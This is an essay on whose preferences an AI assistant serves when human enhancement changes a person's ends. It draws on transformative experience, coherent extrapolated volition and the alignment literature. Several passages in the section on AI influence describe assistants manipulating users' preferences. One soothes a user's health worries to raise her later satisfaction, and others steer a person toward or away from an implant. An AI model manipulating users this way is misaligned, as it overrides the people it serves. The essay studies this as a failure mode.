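# Whose Preferences Count After Radical Enhancement of Human Minds

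## The question and a worked case

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise abilities that were not diseased or impaired. A person whose thinking is greatly enhanced may also come to want different things, and whoever acts for her (a doctor, a guardian, an AI assistant) must then choose between her old and new wishes. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) traces the philosophical debate on enhancement to the 1980s, with most of the writing coming after 1990. That debate has mainly concerned the person deciding whether to change. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have faced the related question of what a system should do for a user whose preferences change.

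### Mara

Mara is a teacher, and an AI manages her time and savings. She wants a brain implant that would take her reasoning well past that of any mathematician who has lived, because she thinks being cleverer would make her a better teacher. She expects her goals to stay the same, but the implant changes them. After the operation she cares about mathematics and little about teaching.

Suppose that before the operation, and again after it, Mara scores a year of teaching and a year of the enhanced life.

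| | A year of teaching | A year of the enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's present self | 10 | 4 |
| Mara's enhanced self | 2 | 20 |

By her present preferences, leaving teaching for the enhanced life makes each year 6 points worse, but by her enhanced preferences it makes each year 18 points better. Comparing these numbers assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which only some of the rules below require. Nobody could be sure of the table's bottom row before the operation. The operation may be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that teaches what could not be known without it and also changes a person's core preferences.

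### Two decisions

Before the operation, Mara's AI must decide whether to help her get the implant by finding a clinic, releasing her savings and clearing her calendar. Months later, after the operation, it must decide whose instructions to follow. Suppose that Mara, while still a teacher, told it to put a tenth of her income into a library for her school and to turn down anything that would take her out of the classroom. The enhanced Mara tells it to stop paying for the library and accept a post at a mathematics institute.

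Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Before the operation, only the unenhanced Mara exists, and if the AI's refusal stops the implant, no enhanced Mara will ever exist to resent it. But she is asking for the implant in the mistaken belief that her ends will survive it. Doing what she asks would therefore not serve what she cares about, and an AI that could foresee this should at least warn her. After the operation, it is too late to correct the mistake. The only Mara now wants mathematics, and an AI that keeps her in the classroom leaves her 18 points a year worse off by her own count. Someone could consistently think that the AI should have tried to talk Mara out of the implant and that, once she has it, the AI should do as she says.

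### Terms

Blackford's working definition of enhancement covers technological interventions that raise capacities which are not diseased, injured or otherwise impaired, whether or not the result stays within the normal human range. A memory implant is therefore enhancement in a healthy student but treatment in a patient with dementia. The distinction is not always clear, and Blackford gives the example of ageing, which a bioengineer might class as a disease, though most people in the debate count efforts to stop it as enhancement.

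The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose distinction Blackford adopts, separates moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings. Radical enhancement, which includes Mara's implant, takes them far past that, to an intellect well beyond Einstein's, say, or a life much longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. Some cases fall in between. Blackford leaves open how to classify a drug-assisted hundred metres in 9.2 seconds, though a runner with a cheetah's speed is plainly radical. Brey (2008), in *Human Enhancement and Personal Identity*, draws a similar line using weightlifting. He gives the record as 472 kilograms, so a technology that helps someone lift 400 produces an exceptional human, while one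 that helps him lift 600 produces something no human has been.

Enhancements also differ in what they act on. *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown, 2022) sorts the debate into physical enhancement, cognitive enhancement, and a group that includes emotive, moral and motivational enhancement. Cognitive enhancement improves thinking, memory, attention or learning. From here on, motivational enhancement means a deliberate change to what a person wants, feels or is moved by, including attempts to make people morally better. Lyreskog and McKeown observe that people who favour one type often reject another. Mara would like to do the same but cannot, because the cognitive enhancement she asks for brings an unintended change in her motivation.

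A person's ends are the things she wants for their own sake, and her means are the things she wants because they get her something else. People often change their means while keeping their ends. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) finds this pattern across several lines of psychological research. Mara changes a means if she gives up marking by hand because software does it faster, and an end if she stops caring about teaching. Her present values are her ends before the implant, and her enhanced values are her ends after it.

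### Four rules

Most proposals for what the AI should do come down to one of four rules, or a blend of them.

- Present values: the AI serves the ends Mara held before the implant, which favour teaching by 10 to 4.
- Enhanced values: the AI serves the ends Mara holds after the implant, or would hold if she had it, which favour the enhanced life by 20 to 2.
- A weighted mix: the AI gives each self a weight and combines their scores, so that with equal weights teaching comes to 6 and the enhanced life to 12.
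- Idealised values: the AI serves the ends Mara would hold under specified better conditions, such as full information, whether or not she ever reaches them.

The table has no row for the last rule because someone would first have to work out what the better-informed Mara would want, which is part of the rule's difficulty. The best-known related proposal in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which applies the idea to humanity as a whole. The other three rules appear almost unchanged in work on training AI from human feedback. For a user whose moral preferences have changed, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers using the latest preferences, earlier ones, or some combination, depending on why they changed.

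### Why the AI cannot stay out of it

A designer can't avoid this choice by having the AI do as it is told, because Mara has given it two conflicting instructions. If the AI obeys the most recent one, it follows the enhanced-values rule. If it does nothing, her old standing orders stay in force and the money keeps going to the library, so it follows the present-values rule by default.

Asking the public does not help much either. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, many of them because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Mara's AI could follow that preference and still not know which version of Mara should decide.

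The same problem arises in far more ordinary cases. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does next, it goes against either her earlier preferences or her current ones. They also show that designers who ignore this conflict have usually settled it by accident. A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment, while a system that learns someone's preferences once and then optimises for them scores her whole future by her initial preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more broadly that standard practice treats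 preferences as static, which leaves it unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences have changed.

This is harder than a conflict between two fixed sets of preferences, because the AI can influence which set Mara ends up with. Suppose the AI scores each year by the values Mara holds in that year. A year of teaching then scores 10 and a year of the enhanced life scores 20, so the AI has a reason to talk her into the operation even if she never raised the subject. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in the case of Alice. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content, an outcome her earlier self might have found horrifying.

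*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether present AI systems change what people say they value. In this preregistered experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire on their value priorities. Some discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to act as a thinking partner without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a model shifted towards personal concerns such as achievement, and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. This is far from changing anyone's ends, but the models did affect stated priorities despite being told not to advocate any values.

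Longer exposure may have more lasting effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal activations to control how far it sought a relationship with its users, and found that relationship-seeking versions could create demand for more AI companionship. The product itself produced some of the desire for it, which is also the worry in Mara's case.

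An AI that keeps acting on a person's old values also influences her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, based on her past, and its behaviour pulls her back towards that estimate. When circumstances change, strongly aligned users can get stuck with values that no longer suit them. The model assumes this pull, so the result shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure any effect on real users. Mara's AI, for example, could keep her a teacher by filling her calendar with school events.

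Kanwal and Tran conclude that preventing all AI influence on preferences is implausible, and that the task is to govern that influence. Carroll and colleagues reached a compatible result by comparing eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each definition either led to influence the person might not want or was so cautious that in many settings it allowed only inaction. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably as their preferences change, without a theory of how to do it.

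### What the technology can do now

Mara's implant is not available to buy. Existing brain-computer interfaces mostly read signals from the brain to control a device, and the people who have them are patients. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 systematic review, counted 80 individual users across 112 studies. Only 17.9% of the studies assessed clinical outcomes; most measured how well the device decoded signals or the user performed a task.

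Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024 and can move a computer cursor by thinking, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. The title refers to a Silicon Valley ambition to join human and artificial intelligence in one mind, but Vance says the world is still in the "very early days" of it. The British trial of the same implant is open only to people who cannot walk and have lost most or all manual control of a computer or phone, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. The trial now has seven participants, and its lead investigator says it aims to return autonomy to people with severe paralysis, according to the centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

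Brain-computer interfaces are developing quickly by medical standards. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that the leading companies are moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials, the kind that support regulatory approval. Alexander also describes a stroke patient with a single implant that both stimulates his brain to aid recovery and lets him control a computer. Safety evidence lags behind. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and does not treat any design as generally safe.

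The closest thing to cognitive enhancement in this literature is neurofeedback, in which people train themselves using a live display of their brain activity. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 update for clinicians, lists cognitive gains from it in patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or dementia. Because these patients' capacities are impaired, this is treatment under the definition above.

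Progress in drugs and genetics has not brought an implant like Mara's any closer. Brey wrote in 2008 about "smart drugs" that boost memory and alertness, and stimulants can sharpen attention for some hours, but no drug gives a healthy adult powers of reasoning that no human has had. He called human genetic enhancement largely science fiction. Gene editing has since become a treatment for some inherited blood disorders, but still no procedure raises a healthy adult's intelligence by changing her genes. Embryo selection only chooses among combinations of genes the parents already carry, and it happens before there is a person whose values could change.

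## Sorting a changed preference: noise, better information or new ends

Mara's AI has to choose between her present and enhanced values only if the two really differ. People often change what they ask for without changing their values. They may have been tired, learned something, or found an easier way to get what they always wanted. Personalised assistants tend not to check whether a user's values have changed. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, they target the preferences they currently infer for a user, regardless of what caused those preferences to change.

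A more careful AI could sort a changed request by checking for four things in order. The examples assume that Mara is still an ordinary teacher, without the implant.

1. No real change (noise). Mara books an evening course, cancels it the next day and books it again at the weekend. Her ends are the same, and she simply finds the choice a close one. The AI should put off anything that is hard to undo, point out that she keeps switching, and ask again when she has time to think.
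2. The same ends with better information. Mara moves her library order to another bookseller after learning that the first is about to go bankrupt. The AI should follow the new instruction, and if it heard about the bankruptcy before she did, it should have told her.
3. The same ends with more ability. Mara learns to program and scraps the paper marking system she had told the AI to maintain. The AI should help with the new system, after checking that it still does what she valued in the old one.
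4. New ends. Mara stops caring whether her pupils can read. The AI should not treat her new instructions as corrections of the old ones, and it should avoid irreversible steps until it has settled whose wishes to follow.

Noise is comparatively easy to handle because Mara has only one set of ends, and the AI has to measure it properly. Better information and more ability are easy because the earlier Mara would agree with the later one if she could see what had happened. Serving her old values, her new ones or a mix of them then leads to the same action. These three rules conflict only when her ends have changed.

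Standard theories of choice exclude that last possibility because, as Dietrich and List (2011) observe, they assume that a rational person's fundamental preferences are fixed. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares this approach, in which only a person's information changes, with more permissive models in which her prior beliefs, and then her desires, can change too. An AI built on the strictest model would have to explain Mara's indifference to reading by something she had learned. It could always do so, for instance by supposing that she had always wanted stimulating work and had discovered that teaching wasn't stimulating. But this credits her with a desire nobody had any reason to suspect, and the AI would then discard her old instructions as mistakes.

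### Why choices alone do not settle it

The November 2025 paper *Moral Change or Noise?* shows how hard it is to sort changes in preference by watching what people choose. Researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years of life gained, child dependants, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart.

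Those 404 people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and less so when the features conflicted.

Switching at that rate does not require anyone to change her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the model of imperfect choice that AI researchers use most often, called Boltzmann rationality:

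P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the value she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always chooses the best option. If two options differ in expected value by d, she picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βd)). When βd is 2, she picks the worse option 12% of the time, even though what she wants has not changed.

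The kidney researchers argue that the switching was more than random noise, partly because people switched more on pairs they found difficult. But the Boltzmann model predicts the same pattern from noise alone, since d is small for difficult pairs. Their better evidence for real change comes from fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but unlikely to be due to chance.

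The researchers then split people at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted models were. They found 147 people steady on both, 153 unsteady on both and 104 steady on only one. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. We can't tell from their choices whether they were tired and taking a short cut, in which case an AI should ignore the change, or had worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change.

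This affects how well an AI can serve someone. Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as the training data aged. The researchers conclude that it is hard to tell why a person's preference changed, even from repeated choices, because choices don't record reasons. Their experiment collected laypeople's answers to invented cases over days rather than years, so it can't show how often people's ends change. Reasons would still be hard to infer from choices in a longer study.

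Making better assumptions about human error does not fully solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favoring simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that a person reliably chooses what she likes least, so Mara's AI will have to ask her for her reasons.

### Fred and the two boxes

To separate better information from new ends, the AI can ask whether the present self would change its mind if it learned what the enhanced self knows and nothing else about it changed. If so, the two selves have the same ends but different beliefs. If the present self understands all of this information and still disagrees, their ends differ.

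Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. One of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asked for box A. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. If someone tells him where the diamond is, he will ask for box B, but his end, getting the diamond, will not have changed.

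Yudkowsky says a helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Any of these could get Fred his diamond, but only the first two let him confirm that she has understood him. If she moves the diamond in secret and Fred wanted box A for some other reason, such as the carving on its lid, she may never find out.

News can change a person's ends as well as her beliefs. Suppose Mara hears that a former pupil has died, and afterward she can't bear to be in a classroom. The news has changed what she wants, but it hasn't shown her a better way to get something she already wanted. So the test should also require the AI to check that the new fact bears on an end she already had, as the diamond's location does for Fred.

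Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. He advises people not to go beyond short distances on a friend's behalf, since they are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a very powerful machine. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it on Fred's orders would not be helping him. Mara's AI, which runs her calendar and savings, is more like the friend than the genie.

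### Where the test fails

The test stops working when the present self cannot understand the facts. In a second version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone asks him how to design one. He would need years of teaching, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible Freds would end up with different designs, in which case there is no single answer to what Fred would say if he knew more.

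The AI can sometimes get around this by describing consequences instead. Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. The unenhanced Mara might not follow an argument for a new way of investing her savings, but she would understand that it should buy more library books. This fails when she can't grasp the consequence itself, such as a theorem beautiful enough to spend a life on.

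Experiences Mara cannot imagine cause a similar problem. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, notes that someone may want a thing only because he has not pictured it concretely, and that imagination can also create new desires. For ordinary changes, informing someone can therefore include a vivid description or a week's trial. Nobody can offer Mara a trial week with a mind that no human has had. If a description of enhanced mathematics does not appeal to her, she may not care for it, or the description may have failed to convey what it is like.

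The test is also hard to apply when a person's ends change because her reasoning has improved. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate set of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simpler plan using three ropes and a teddy bear. He counts greater intelligence as the same kind of improvement as extra time. This causes no trouble as long as she still wants the banana. But if the extra thinking led her to stop wanting it, telling her present self the conclusion would not reproduce the thinking, and she might reject the conclusion.

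### Whether reasoning alone can change ends

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether better thinking alone can change a person's ends. The answer determines whether an enhancement that improves only thinking could give someone ends that conflict with their earlier ones.

Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve her end. These two conditions roughly match the cases of better information and more ability. If Hume was right, then someone who has her facts straight and chooses effective means is not mistaken in wanting what she wants, and being cleverer would not by itself give her a new end.

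Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. He tests this rule on an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up comfortably, knowing only vaguely that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers with lung disease and low wages, whose employers use violence to keep out unions. She is shocked and starts handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her awareness of the suffering moved her without any earlier desire to relieve it.

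Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock is evidence of an earlier desire that people not suffer, because people feel dismay when they learn that things they care about are going badly. The desire was dormant, like his own wish that his mother come to no harm, which he rarely thinks about. He then imagines Pinkerton, who watches the same film and understands it just as well, but dislikes working-class people and looks for a job helping the employers break the union. Both know the same facts, so the difference must come from what each already wanted. Since everyone agrees that desires such as hunger move people, Sinhababu thinks it simpler to explain Roberta the same way than to add a second source of motivation.

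Pinkerton does show that facts alone don't determine what a person will do. The appeal to dormant desires is weaker, because it can be made for almost any change. If the enhanced Mara loves mathematics, a Humean can say she always had a dormant love of order. Sinhababu also defends his view as a truth about human psychology and accepts that other kinds of mind might work differently. This limit matters more for Mara than for Roberta, because a radically enhanced mind could be one of those other kinds.

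Like Hume, Williams starts from a person's existing motivations, but he allows deliberation to change them much more. A person's reasons must connect to what he calls her motivational set, which includes her loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as her desires. Deliberation can add to this set and remove things from it, but must begin with something already in it. In his example from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to become a soldier because his ancestors were soldiers, while Owen hates everything about army life. Williams thinks the family's claim is false if no deliberation could lead Owen from what he cares about to joining the army.

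This lets Mara's AI look for a sound path from her reasons for teaching to mathematical research, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. There may be one if she teaches because she loves the moment when a child understands something, but probably not if she teaches because she loves the company of children.

Followers of Kant reject Hume's starting point. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, sets out Christine Korsgaard's argument that every rational being can be moved by reason itself. On her view, when a good reason fails to move someone, grief, rage or illness may have got in the way, and the reason still holds. Russell objects that Korsgaard never explains how reason alone could make someone act. She compares being moved by a reason with being convinced by a sound argument, but he answers that believing something is not the same as acting.

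The dispute over whether reason can do more than serve people's existing desires is still open. In *Moral Motivation*, Michael Huemer argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgments that motivate people regardless of what they desire. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up his earlier account of how reason could criticise what people want for its own sake, but thinks a better one can be built from an understanding of what it is to be an agent.

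If Korsgaard is right, better thinking alone could give Mara ends that don't derive from her old ones. On Williams's view, it could change her ends a great deal, but only through steps that began with what she already cared about. Whichever view is right, an implant could also change what she wants without any reasoning, because it acts on the same brain that produces her desires. An AI therefore can't assume that a device sold as purely cognitive will leave her ends unchanged.

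### Sorting Mara's requests

Before the operation, Mara is mistaken, like Fred, because she is wrong about what the implant will do to her ends. If she withdraws her request once the AI has warned her, she wanted the implant only because of that mistake, just as Fred wanted box A only because of his. If she understands the risk and still wants the operation, the AI can't refuse on the ground that she is making Fred's mistake.

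After the operation, the AI should sort each new instruction. It can check for noise by asking Mara on different days, and again once she has recovered from surgery. Suppose she keeps telling it to stop paying for the library. If her reason is that the school is about to close, she has better information. If she has devised a reading programme that teaches more children for the same money, she has the same ends and more ability. The earlier Mara would accept either reason, so the AI can stop the payments without overriding anyone. If she no longer cares whether the pupils read, her ends have changed.

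Her decision to leave the classroom for the mathematics institute may be harder to sort, because a clever person can present new ends as ways of serving old ones. She might say that her research will eventually help more children than she could ever teach. The AI can run the test in reverse and ask whether she would still take the post if the research helped no children. If she would, helping children is not her reason for taking it. Similarly, Yudkowsky's Fred says he wants to kill a man called Steve to protect other people, but a look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve.

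Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely modified themselves, regret after a modification might seem as ordinary as regret after opening the wrong box. That is plausible for Fred, who already hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Mara never hoped to stop caring about teaching, so her lack of regret afterwards does not show that she was mistaken before.

After the operation, the AI can no longer show the new facts to the teacher as she was before and see whether she agrees. It can only consult what she said earlier, so before the operation it should ask her what she wants from her work and why, and which discoveries would make her give it up.

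## Whether anyone can make an informed choice to be enhanced

Suppose the AI has warned Mara that the implant may change her ultimate goals, and she still wants it. She understands the surgery, but she does not know what it is like to reason far beyond any living mathematician or how she would feel about it, and nobody can tell her. If that ignorance is deep enough, her agreement is weaker evidence that the implant would be good for her than her agreement to an ordinary operation would be.

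### Paul's two kinds of transformation

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. You would gain immortal strength and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of farm animals. All your friends have accepted, and they love it. When you ask what it is like, they say that a human can't understand. Paul thinks that you can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you know only one of them. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the choice either, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

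Paul defines a transformative experience as one that combines two changes, which can also happen separately. An epistemic transformation gives you new knowledge, and a personal transformation changes your core preferences or what it is like to be you. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit that some people adore and others find disgusting, causes only the first. Until you have tasted it, you can't say whether you would rather have it than pineapple for breakfast, but it won't transform you personally, so you might as well try it. Paul's main real-life example of both together is having a first child. A case closer to Mara's is a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant.

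The two changes interfere with different parts of an ordinary expected-value calculation, which scores an action like this:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

To evaluate an action, the chooser multiplies the probability of each possible outcome o by its value to her, U(o), and adds up the results. An epistemic change leaves her without a figure for U(o). A personal change gives her two versions of U, one from before and one from after, and the formula does not specify which to use. If Mara faced only the personal change, she could argue about whether the score of 4 or 20 for the enhanced life should count. Because she faces both changes, she has to choose between two sets of scores without knowing one of them.

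This problem arises only under certain assumptions about how people decide. As Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience*, Paul assumes that people consult values that really exist in their minds, that what an outcome would be like affects how they value it, and that imagining the outcome is the right way to assess it. Economists who infer preferences from choices avoid the problem, because they take whatever Mara consistently chooses to be what she prefers. But their approach doesn't help Mara decide what to choose.

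### Lyreskog and McKeown's argument

Lyreskog and McKeown apply Paul's problem to enhancement. They call a choice rational if it fits the chooser's own values.

1. A choice is rational only if the chooser considers sufficient substantial information.
2. Nobody can get sufficient substantial information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.
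4. So in some cases nobody can rationally choose to be enhanced.

They support the need for information with the example of a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must pick one of two boxes. One is orange, fluffy and faintly noisy, and the other is purple, shiny and loud. Both contain money, but one contains much more. She knows a good deal about the boxes, but nothing that indicates which holds more money, so it can't be true that she ought to pick the purple one. That changes if the host tells her that purple boxes always hold the bigger prize.

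The example shows that she has no reason to prefer either box, but not that picking one would be irrational, and she would be foolish to walk away from both. "Sufficient" information must therefore mean enough to favour one option over another, which can be much less than full knowledge.

The claim that transformative experiences rule out such information is, as Lyreskog and McKeown acknowledge, a matter of definition. But the definition covers only what an experience is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that people can often judge how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. Hardly anyone knows what a year of isolation in a high-security prison is like, but people know without trying it that it is bad. The argument also requires that people can't know the value of an experience in advance, which does not follow from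 the definition and has to be shown case by case.

Lyreskog and McKeown's best example is space travel. Many astronauts say that seeing the Earth from space profoundly changed their outlook, and hearing earlier astronauts describe it does not seem to have lessened the change. Reactions also differ. After returning from the Moon, Buzz Aldrin found "no project worth pouring myself into" and struggled with alcoholism for years. Earlier travellers can tell a new astronaut how people tend to react, but not how she will react.

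It is easier to accept that some enhancements would be transformative. Lyreskog and McKeown give the example of an IQ of 500. For moral enhancement, they quote someone diagnosed with psychopathy who reports feeling emotions at between zero and two on a dial of ten, where most people feel them at seven or eight. They leave open whether gaining an ordinary conscience would transform this person. They think it probably would transform the most extreme psychopaths, whom the psychopathy expert Kent Kiehl describes as having no conscience at all, because it would open up a new dimension of life to them. They suggest that a leap from ordinary to radically enhanced empathy might do the same for everyone else. These are analogies, because nobody has made either leap, but they are plausible. Lesser enhancements may be more like learning to swim, which Lyreskog and McKeown do not count as transformative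 for most people, partly because a beginner can learn a lot by watching others.

Even if the argument works, it does not justify a ban, and Lyreskog and McKeown do not want one, since they would not forbid parenthood or trips to the Moon either. The argument also causes trouble for people who decline, because someone who turns the vampires down can't know what she is missing. Lyreskog and McKeown answer that a person can rationally stay as she is, because she knows that life and how she values it. But she can't compare two lives by knowing only one of them. If ignorance undermines Mara's reasons for saying yes, it also undermines some of her reasons for saying no.

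### Spreading probabilities over future feelings

The most direct reply is to treat uncertainty about your own future feelings like any other uncertainty. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She doesn't know how she would value being a parent, but she can ask people who are parents. Suppose 30% of them score it at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If she takes those percentages as her own chances, and is sure that her application would succeed, the expected value of applying is

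0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If staying childless scores 0, she should not apply, and she has reached that answer without knowing what being a parent is like. But the answer is sensitive to the exact figures. If 20% of parents had scored parenthood at −12 and 70% at 3, the total would be 0.7 and she should apply.

Paul accepts the arithmetic but thinks that a person who decides this way is no longer deciding for herself. She compares it to letting "Big Data" determine your future. Pettigrew replies in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that the chooser uses the survey as evidence about herself. If she learned that the people surveyed had tastes drastically different from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on their answers, whereas someone merely deferring to the majority would not. This seems right, since a person who reads reviews before booking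 a hotel is still trying to please herself.

The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a different problem, which Pettigrew discusses. The prospective parent might be male, be gay, or have little family support, and parents like him might answer quite differently from parents in general. Moss says that unless he can rule out such a difference, his percentages do not amount to knowledge and can't justify so serious a decision. Pettigrew objects that the same would be true of a doctor who knows only that a treatment worked in 98% of trial cases. He is right that the problem is not special to transformative experiences, but it still matters to anyone whose evidence comes from a few unusual people.

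### Learning from other people

Dougherty and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the value of something you have never experienced. The first is to ask people who have tried it. In their example, a funfair has a free Mystery Closet that gives each visitor an experience almost nobody has had before. Every one of thousands of visitors says they greatly valued it, so you would be sensible to go in. The second is to watch how others behave. A dog bounding along a beach is plainly enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog. The third is to compare it with things you have experienced. If you hate soy sauce and anchovies, you will probably hate Vegemite.

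These methods can supply a missing score, but not a way to decide whose score to use. If everyone with Mara's implant loved it, she would have good evidence that she would love it too and that her enhanced self would give the new life something like 20. But she would not have learned that it was good by the standards of a teacher who gives it 4. The Mystery Closet is an easier case because visitors come out with the same tastes they went in with. Pettigrew responds to the conflict by giving each self's scores a weight, which raises further questions.

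### Choosing for other reasons

Paul's solution is to ask whether you want to discover who you will become, rather than which life will be better. Your answer depends only on what you want now.

The appeal to the value of discovery has found little favour. Villiger reports the objection that if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, as Paul holds, it can outweigh the value of discovery too. Nor does a wish to discover help someone choose between two transformative options, such as emigrating and having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that curiosity is a poor reason for becoming a parent because it leaves out the child. Mara has no such dependant, although her pupils would lose a teacher.

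People can also choose a new life for reasons that have little to do with what it will feel like. The same entry describes the philosopher Rachel McKinnon's argument that someone whose present life is bad enough can rationally choose gender transition without knowing what it will be like. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that it could be rational to choose enhancement in order to explore new mental states, to change for its own sake, or to join a group whose members are already enhanced. They add that advocates of enhancement seldom offer these reasons.

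Mara's reason is of this kind, since she wants to teach better rather than have a new experience. But it holds only if she still wants to teach afterwards, and the AI has warned her that she may not.

### When nobody has gone first

Most of these replies depend on other people having already made the change. The first person to receive Mara's implant would have nobody to ask or watch. She could compare it with taking stimulants or getting better at mathematics through practice, but she would be extrapolating a long way from small changes. She could still assign probabilities in the way Pettigrew describes, but she would have almost nothing to base them on.

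A chooser may not know every possible outcome, let alone which one she will get, so she can't assign probabilities to them all. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) argue in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* that this is the real difficulty in Paul's cases. They suggest adding a "catch-all" for whatever she has failed to imagine. Suppose Mara thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will be something she has imagined, with an average value of 2, and a 20% chance that it won't. The implant is worth having as long as the unimagined results average better than −8.

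Steele and Stefánsson say Mara should value the catch-all by asking how someone exactly like her, but aware of more, would judge it. If she is unsure, she should average over the judgments such a person might make. They restrict this rule to cases where greater awareness is the only change. The rule would suit an implant that improved Mara's understanding without changing what she cares about, but not one that stopped her caring about teaching.

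Wanting to discover what happens is the reason for choosing enhancement that holds up best without data about other people, and being first may even add to the appeal. Wanting to escape an intolerable life also holds up, provided that the new life is unlikely to be worse.

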